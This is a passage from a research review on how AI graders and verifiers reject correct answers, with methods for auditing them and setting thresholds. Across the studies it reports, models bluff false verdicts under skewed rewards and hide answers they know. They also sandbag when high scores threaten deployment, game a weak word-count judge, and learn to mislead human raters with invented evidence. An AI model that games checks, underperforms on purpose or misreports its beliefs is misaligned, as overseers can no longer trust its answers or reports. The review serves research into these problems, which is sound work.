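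Later theory also suggests that the kind of error matters. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that too much optimization can make a strong student rely too heavily on weak labels. In Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), simple linear learners inherit the supervisor errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's error rate alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much of the error a student will copy.

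Better training methods can reduce the loss, at least on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a weak teacher and a strong student. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results did not carry over to production.

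All of these studies measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether a student has come to believe a false answer or still represents the true one. In one relevant experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read true answers from a model's internal activations. Its average accuracy was 72% on the original models and 78% on models fine-tuned on the weak labels. Fine-tuning on these imperfect labels made the true answers easier to read from the activations, even though the models' own answers repeated some of the labels' errors.

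Another approach is to do without the supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model. A Claude 4 Sonnet-based assistant trained without human labels performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. But consistent labels may track something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several related methods could judge if political statements were factually correct. Most sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

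### Credit for "I don't know"

In the opening example, admitting ignorance earned nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" is never the best response. An answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

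Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Asked three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A grader that rejects those dates is correct. The problem is that "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, which a change in scoring can fix. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the grader is accurate, answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

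When a grader rejects true answers, it applies that penalty to them as well. For the two answers in the opening example, the expected scores would be:

| *t* | Penalty | Unusual answer, perfect grader | Unusual answer, example grader | Conventional answer, example grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.275 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.45 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 | −1.90 | −0.84 |

With the middle penalty, the doubted answer still scores highest. With the largest, the model scores highest by saying it doesn't know, even though it is 90% sure of the unusual answer and the instructions require only 75% confidence. A penalty that discourages guessing can therefore also discourage a model from saying what it knows.

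This can happen even when the grader treats all correct answers alike. The hypothetical verifier from the first section accepts 75% of correct answers. With a penalty of 3 for a rejected answer, even an answer that is certain to be correct has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the model gains nothing by giving it.

### The closest experiment

These calculations show which answers would earn reward, but training might not produce the behavior they predict. We found no experiment that varied how often a grader rejects correct answers and then measured the model's honesty. The closest is *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which varied the reward for honest answers.

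In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward *r* if a program confirms the failure. If it says the function is correct, it earns *b* without any check, so it can always earn *b* by bluffing that a buggy function is correct. They ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles with the same structure, where the model can bluff that a conclusion follows from given rules or try to show that it doesn't.

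Let *p* be the share of the model's supporting evidence that the checker accepts before reinforcement learning. An honest verdict receives an average reward of *pr* and the bluff receives *b*, so the model should stay honest when *pr*/*b* is above 1. A run counts as collapsed if the model ends up giving honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but on the puzzles, every run that started from the original models at a ratio of 0.80 did.

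At ratios just below 1, some runs recovered because the model got better at producing valid evidence. On the easier puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs lost most of their honesty at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. A control started with the same average reward but rewarded honest verdicts at random, regardless of whether the evidence was valid. All nine control runs at ratios below 1 collapsed.

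The lottery is the closest thing here to wrongful rejection. On the easier puzzles, it gave no reward for 23% of valid evidence. But it also rewarded 77% of invalid evidence, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the ordinary runs, *p* was below 1 because the model's evidence was often wrong and the checker correctly rejected it. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test whether the formula also holds for a checker's mistakes. If it does, a checker that wrongly rejected 40% of valid evidence would lower a ratio of 1.25 to 0.75, which is low enough for collapse.

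They tested whether the collapsed models had forgotten the truth. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to the activations of the model for the easier puzzles, and afterward they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The collapsed models had kept the distinction but stopped reporting it, as we would expect from the opening example. This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to misreport, though it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and an artificial task.

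Raising the reward for honest answers to offset wrongful rejection can go too far. At a ratio of 3, two small programming models learned to report bugs so readily that they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Making honest answers more likely to pass worked better. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with rewards only for valid evidence. They then cut the reward for honesty to a level at which the untrained model's honesty had fallen to between 4% and 15%. The trained model stayed at least 67% honest.

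A model may also respond to what it believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models that have learned different things about what a grader rewards. In one test, a model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise. It broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. If a model learned that graders dislike unusual answers, it might hide them even from a grader that would have accepted them.

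### Rewarding candor separately

One remedy is to reward the model's account of what it did separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that has cheated can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

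Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% seems to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

The confession judge can make mistakes too, and if it wrongly rejects too many honest admissions, the model again has a reason to lie. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, consider a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking successfully, so faking earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, admitting the cheating earns more than denying it only if the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

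Barak and colleagues expect honest admissions to pass because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated. In one experiment, they deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge caught fewer and fewer of the bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

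Confessions could help with the opening example. The model could give the conventional answer, get its 0.54, and then report that it thought the unusual answer was more likely. But the judge can check a word count much more easily than a claim about what the model believes, and a judge that finds the unusual answer implausible might reject the confession for the same reason.

Barak and colleagues' closest test concerns sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training, but in most of the apparent failures the model admitted to submitting wrong answers and left out why. That partial admission would be useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

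A confession comes after the misbehavior and doesn't prevent it. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept. The model mostly failed to confess when it was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, so confessions are unlikely to recover a true answer that training has made the model stop believing.

### Lenient graders reward persuasion

The opening example also supports the case for strictness, because the grader accepts half of all false conventional answers. If it accepted only 20% of them, the expected reward would be 0.27 for the conventional answer and 0.275 for the unusual one. The honest, unusual answer would then have a slight advantage, even though the grader accepted unusual answers no more often. But the added strictness has to target false conventional answers. If a higher threshold halved all four acceptance rates, the expected reward for the conventional answer would still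 be almost twice that for the unusual one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed what lenient grading can do in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a text and ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

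| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got more answers right. Without being told to mislead anyone, they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and even the wrong ones passed tests that the human judges wrote.

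These models had 7 billion parameters, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their size. The word-count experiment is a later example from a much stronger model. Catching more of these errors doesn't have to reduce the number of correct answers. In tests by Moya and colleagues that included a language model, auditing some of the answers reduced the accepted errors and made correct answers more common.

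Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness rather than human approval. The models got more answers right and misled people much less, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the models had no reason to improve their explanations, and people often marked themselves as unsure. The judges had too readily approved wrong answers that were well argued, but they had also withheld approval from correct answers that were poorly argued. Telling them to be more skeptical would probably have led them to approve fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, unless the models also learned to explain their answers better, as in legibility training.

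## How to measure the trade-off and decide how strict to be

A developer who makes a grader stricter usually sees the wrong answers it accepts but not the correct answers it rejects. Accepted wrong answers tend to cause trouble later, when a program crashes or a reader finds the mistake, but few people look at a rejected answer again. Siler, Lee and Bero could identify good papers that medical journals had rejected, but only because other journals published them. Rejected AI answers rarely get a second review, so someone has to search for the false negatives.

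### Auditing a sample of rejections

The simplest method is to draw rejected answers at random and have a more reliable judge grade them. Suppose a verifier grades 10,000 answers and rejects 7,000. The developer audits 350 of the rejections and finds that 21, or 6%, are correct. This implies that the verifier rejected about 420 correct answers in all. If 2,850 of the 3,000 accepted answers are correct, there were about 3,270 correct answers, and the false-negative rate is 420/3,270, or about 13%.

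Because the 6% estimate rests on only 21 cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 4% to 9%. The verifier may therefore have rejected between 277 and 630 correct answers, which would put its false-negative rate between 9% and 18%. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many audits.

The auditor's mistakes can matter just as much. Most rejected answers really are wrong, so even a careful auditor has many chances to pass a wrong one. If the auditor passes 2% of the wrong answers, about seven of the 21 apparent false negatives are mistakes, and the estimate falls from 420 to about 280. A second auditor should check every answer the first one wants to restore.

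Developers can also audit a larger share of the rejections that look most likely to be wrong, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 rejected answers scored just below the threshold. The developer audits 175 of these and finds 49 correct, then audits 175 of the other 6,000 and finds four correct. Each audited answer near the threshold represents 5.7 answers, and each of the others represents 34.3, so the developer estimates that the verifier rejected 280 + 137 = 417 correct answers. Pooling the two samples without these weights would give an estimate of 1,060.

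An audit can also run throughout training. Cai and colleagues use a small model to recheck about 10% of rejections, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### Why the training record can't replace an audit

In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible in general to find a verifier's mistakes from the record of a training run, even if that record contains every question, answer and reward.

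Suppose a verifier checks only the last two digits of each answer, and two possible answer keys differ only in the other digits. Every answer the verifier accepts is correct under one key, but some are wrong under the other. If two training runs, one for each key, start from the same model with the same random choices, the model writes the same first answer in both, gets the same reward and is updated in the same way. Every later answer, reward and update is therefore also the same, so an alarm based on the training record would go off in both runs or in neither.

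By the same argument, no method using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. If the verifier accepts two different answers, the first may be correct under one answer key and the second under another, so an update that helps under one key does harm under the other. An audit can rule out some of these keys by providing more information about the task.

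Moya and colleagues assume the verifier accepts every correct answer. But their reasoning also applies to wrongful rejections, because a zero reward looks the same in the record whether the answer was right or wrong.

Penalizing the errors that an audit finds can also make correct answers rarer, because both depend on the same model parameters. This happened at first in a test with a small neural network. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the total probability of accepted answers grows. If the verifier accepts all correct answers, every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction takes from the errors goes to correct answers.

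They tried this on a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint in which those two were right and earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a quarter of them.

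These audits covered only accepted answers. Moya and colleagues note that if the verifier also rejects correct answers, overall correctness can fall even when the correction works, because rejected correct answers may disappear faster than accepted ones replace them. Auditing some rejections would at least show whether this was happening.

### Graders tested against experts

Every audit needs correct verdicts to compare against, and experts are the obvious source for difficult answers. Experts are too expensive to grade everything, so researchers test a weaker grader on problems whose answers experts already know and hope its error rates will be similar on new problems.

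Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets for such tests. Each contains correct and flawed solutions or arguments that specialists have checked. One uses GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and pairs 191 correct solutions with 191 flawed ones that the specialists tried to make convincing. Another consists of GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions, which the team selected so that about 80% of the answers would be wrong. Four of the models they tested did as follows:

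| Grader | Science: correct accepted (TPR) | Science: flawed rejected (TNR) | Medicine: correct accepted (TPR) | Medicine: flawed rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 78.8% |
| o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 98.4% | 47.8% |

All four graders rejected far too many correct science solutions but accepted nearly all correct medical answers. These are old models, but the contrast shows that an error rate measured in one subject can be badly wrong for another. A developer who had tested o3-mini only on medicine would have thought that it never rejected a correct answer, when it rejected almost half of the correct science solutions. Even in medicine, o3-mini was tested on only 62 correct answers, so although it accepted them all, its true false-negative rate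 could be as high as 5%.

For the medical labels, two clinicians answered each question, with a median time of 29 minutes, and could look things up online. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of the results. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the cases a grader would find hardest.

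The experts' expectations may also have mattered. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before this and 57.6% afterward. The doctors who shared the other role showed no such change.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts grade every step of 200 solutions that leading models wrote for recent olympiad problems. Grading the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. The experts graded strictly, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake.

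The weak graders here erred by being lenient. Based on the averages that Pandit and colleagues report, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted about 94% and caught about 79%. The rates also depended on which model had written the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% in GPT-5's, so a false-negative rate measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's.

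### When experts leave the verdict open

Even experts sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the June 2026 round, in which four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions. Two or three specialists reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were "essentially flawless", "requires minor revisions", "requires major revisions" and rejection, and the top two counted as passing.

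*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got "six or seven" of the ten problems right. The number was uncertain because some solutions fell on the border between minor and major revisions. Mathematicians could agree that a proof had a gap but disagree about how easily someone could fill it. Some reviewers asked the editors where the boundaries were. They also often found that the AI systems had written out routine steps in detail but hurried over the hardest ones, where a reader most needs the argument.

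Barkallah and colleagues later turned these reviews into the small test set described earlier. They dropped one system's solutions, which left 29 or 30, and kept only the 16 on which the reviewers agreed. The reviewers had therefore disagreed in some way on nearly half. Some of the disagreement may be due to haste, since the reviewers met for two days to do work that often takes a journal half a year.

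A verifier's score depends on how the developer counts proofs whose correctness is disputed. Suppose a verifier accepts eight of ten clearly correct proofs and rejects five disputed ones. Its true positive rate is 80% if the disputed proofs are excluded and 53% if they all count as correct. Reporting both figures shows how much of the verifier's apparent skepticism depends on the disputed proofs.

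### Waiting for later evidence

Sometimes the best evidence about whether an answer was correct appears months or years after the verifier judged it. A developer can store rejected answers and recheck them when someone publishes a formal proof, repeats the experiment or solves the problem another way.

Formal proofs are arriving much faster than they used to. In October 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for research mathematics.

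Repairs make false negatives harder to count. If a verifier had rejected one of the 14 proofs before it was repaired, the rejection would have been correct for the proof as written, even though the theorem was true. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether to label the final claim or the argument as written, and keep the version that the verifier checked.

A later Lean proof shows that a rejected theorem was true, but the lack of one doesn't show that it was false. So counting only the rejected answers that someone later proves gives a minimum for the number of false negatives. This count also favors answers that people care about. Mathematicians returned to Heegner's paper because others had solved the same famous problem, but they might never have reread a correct proof of an obscure result.

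### The curve behind a pair of error rates

Once the labels exist, a developer can calculate the TPR and false-positive rate at every threshold and plot one against the other as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The three thresholds of the invented verifier in the first section are points on one such curve, which rises from a TPR of 45% at a false-positive rate of 1% to a TPR of 90% at 20%.

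A verifier that accepts answers at random lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Youden's *J* is a point's height above that diagonal. Changing the threshold moves the verifier along its curve, and improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones raises the curve.

Comparing verifiers that reject the same share of flawed solutions helps to separate excess skepticism from lack of ability. On the science solutions in FindTheFlaws, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rejected 95.8% of the flawed ones, but o3-mini accepted 55.5% of the correct ones and Claude only 37.7%, so o3-mini was the better grader at that level of strictness. GPT-4o accepted more correct solutions than either, but also more flawed ones, so a single pair of rates isn't enough to tell whether it was a better grader or just more lenient.

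For systems that try many times until a verifier accepts an answer, the part of the curve near a false-positive rate of zero matters most. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that this region limits how accurate such a system can become, and that small-scale measurements can't predict the limit. This region also needs the most test data to measure. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the verifier will accept only about one of every 1,000 wrong answers tested.

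An average over all answers can hide the cases where a verifier is too skeptical. Suppose a verifier accepts 98% of 900 correct answers to easy questions and 40% of 100 correct answers to hard ones. Its overall TPR is 92%, which looks fine, but splitting the results by difficulty shows that it rejects 60% of the correct answers to hard questions.

Graders could also test whether a verifier penalizes novelty by recording whether each correct answer uses the expected method and comparing the TPR for the two groups, provided the groups are about equally difficult. In First Proof's June round, for example, the AI systems solved some problems with arguments that differed from the mathematicians' own, and the new approach to one of them impressed the reviewers.

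Error rates also need to be measured again during training, because a test before training would miss later changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a weak judge that graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

Splitting the results this way requires larger audits. If the 350 audited rejections divide evenly into three groups with seven correct answers in each, the confidence interval for each group's share of correct answers runs from about 3% to 12%.

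### When to accept an answer

The curve shows which combinations of errors are possible, and choosing among them requires a judgment about harm. Let *c* be the harm of accepting a wrong answer and *b* the loss from rejecting a correct one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Accepting is better when

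(1 − *p*) × *c* < *p* × *b*, which means *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the verifier should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. It should require 90% confidence if a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, and only 10% if the reverse is true. A 10% threshold can be reasonable when someone is choosing which ideas to test, the tests take little effort, and a missed idea can't be recovered.

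The rule also shows which threshold suits the invented verifier, which graded 400 correct and 600 wrong answers. Counting each wrongly rejected answer as a loss of 1, the total losses are:

| Threshold | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Loss if *c* = 0.5 | Loss if *c* = 1 | Loss if *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 120 | **100** | 160 | 1,240 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 115 | **130** | 400 |
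| 0.9 | 220 | 6 | 223 | 226 | **280** |

Each threshold is best for one of the three levels of harm. So whether a verifier that rejects 220 of 400 correct answers is too skeptical depends on how much harm a mistake causes.

Reading a wrong answer is part of that burden. In its next round, in October 2026, First Proof introduced negative scores for incorrect solutions, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero on correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the negative scores account for the work of reading an incorrect proof. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, according to First Proof (2026). Both the problems and the scoring had changed since June, so the improvement can't be treated simply as a higher success rate.

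### When the claim is unlikely to begin with

The probability *p* depends on both the verifier and the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was to be true before anyone checked it. Suppose 1% of claims of some kind are true, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are true, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted claims, or about 15%, are therefore true.

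*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses this in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99. By the decision rule, acting on the claim makes sense only if a wrong acceptance is less than about a fifth as bad as a wrong rejection. For most claims that would change a medical treatment or a piece of critical software, skepticism is right even though the verifier accepted them.

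A claim with a prior of 50% would be about 95% likely to be true after the same verifier accepted it. Demanding the same additional evidence for both claims would be too lenient for one or too strict for the other.

If a second, independent check with the same error rates also accepted the unlikely claim, the probability that the claim is true would rise from 15% to about 77%. A third acceptance would raise it to 98%. But each check also rejects a tenth of the true claims that reach it, so requiring a claim to pass all three, as in pessimistic verification, would accept only 73% of true claims. Checks by similar AI judges are also far from independent, so three acceptances from them would justify much less than 98% confidence.

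The prior has to come from a relevant group of claims. Most short proofs of famous conjectures by outsiders are wrong, which gave mathematicians a reason to doubt Heegner's proof before they read it, but that pattern couldn't show whether his argument had a mistake. A low prior is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but a poor reason to stop examining the evidence.

### A third verdict

A verifier that is unsure doesn't have to choose between accepting and rejecting. It can return "undecided" and send the answer to a slower or more expensive check. If that check costs *k* and always gets the right result, it is worthwhile when *k* is less than both the expected cost of accepting and the expected cost of rejecting. This is true when

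*k*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*c*.

For example, suppose a wrong rejection carries a loss of 10, a wrong acceptance 40 and a further check 4. If the verifier can only accept or reject, it should accept claims that are more than 80% likely to be correct. If it can also send claims for a further check, it should reject those below 40%, accept those above 90% and send the rest for checking. It should still reject the claim with a 15% probability. But if the losses from both mistakes were ten times as large and the loss from a check stayed at 4, the range for checking would widen to between 4% and 99%, and that claim should be checked. The range is narrower if the further check can also be wrong.

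Schoeneberg found parts of Heegner's paper incomprehensible and came close to a verdict of "undecided", but nobody was responsible for settling the matter. Undecided cases that no one reviews are in effect rejected.

In training, the developer also has to decide what reward an undecided answer gets. A reward of zero treats it as wrong. Leaving it out of the update avoids punishing correct answers that are hard to check, but it could also teach the policy to write answers that nobody can check, since those would escape the penalty for mistakes. Rechecking a random share of the undecided answers and penalizing the wrong ones heavily enough would reduce that incentive.

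Developers can also give uncertain verdicts less weight instead of ignoring them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model learned from the majority vote among its own answers, with help from a tool-based verifier that was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it accepted an answer. Giving extra weight to the votes that the verifier accepted beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Using it to discard answers made the results worse.

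### Precision or *J*

Developers choosing a verifier for training have received conflicting advice. Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritizing precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing *J* instead. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement.

When 40% of the answers are correct, the invented verifier's precision is 75% at a threshold of 0.5, 91% at 0.7 and 97% at 0.9. Choosing the threshold by precision would therefore lead to the strictest setting, which has the lowest *J*.

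The learning formula from Rad and colleagues suggests that both sides can be right at different times. The training signal, *J*/*σ*, depends on how often the policy is right, because that changes *σ*, the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups of answers, the formula gives these values:

| Threshold | *J* | Signal when 5% of answers are correct | Signal when 40% are correct | Signal when 80% are correct |
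|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 1.40 | **1.64** |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | **2.51** | **1.49** | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.50 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

When correct answers are rare, the strictest threshold does as well as the middle one, despite its much lower *J*, and the lenient threshold does badly. When most answers are correct, the order reverses. If the verifier's errors are random, a developer might start with a strict threshold and relax it as the policy improves. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it ignores the small groups in which a strict verifier may leave a hard question with no reward.

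It also assumes that the policy can't learn to exploit the verifier. If it can, a low false-positive rate on answers designed to fool the verifier matters more than either average. Precision alone isn't much protection, because raising a threshold improves precision on the test set but the verifier may still accept the answers that exploit it.

Both measures predict training results only roughly. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained verifier that classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A short training run, scored by a more reliable grader than the one that supplied the rewards, is a better test than any single number.

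### What to report

Many of these comparisons are hard to make because researchers describe their verifiers in too little detail. In their survey of October 2026, Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what every study should report. In plain terms, it asks for the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version, settings and the kinds of answers it covers; whether it judges steps or whole answers; any limit on output length; and, separately, the grader used for the final evaluation |
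| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or *J* with a confidence interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or follow a pattern; results of attempts to fool an AI verifier; how often a response is invalid |
| Training | Rewards from a trusted grader beside the rewards used in training; the last version of the model as well as the best; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
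| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparisons with random rewards and rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model; results for separate problems and categories |
| Training without answer keys | How often the rewards themselves were right, and not only the answers that served as labels |
| Data | Checked answer keys; training examples from other models filtered by true correctness; the verifier's verdicts and the code |

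Without the comparison with random rewards, a researcher could credit a poor verifier with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while rewards based on the correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

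The list covers false negatives better than most current papers because it includes both error rates and a separate test for each kind of error. It leaves out how much harm researchers assign to each mistake. A reader who knows both rates but not *b* and *c* can compare two verifiers, but can't tell whether either one is too strict for its purpose.
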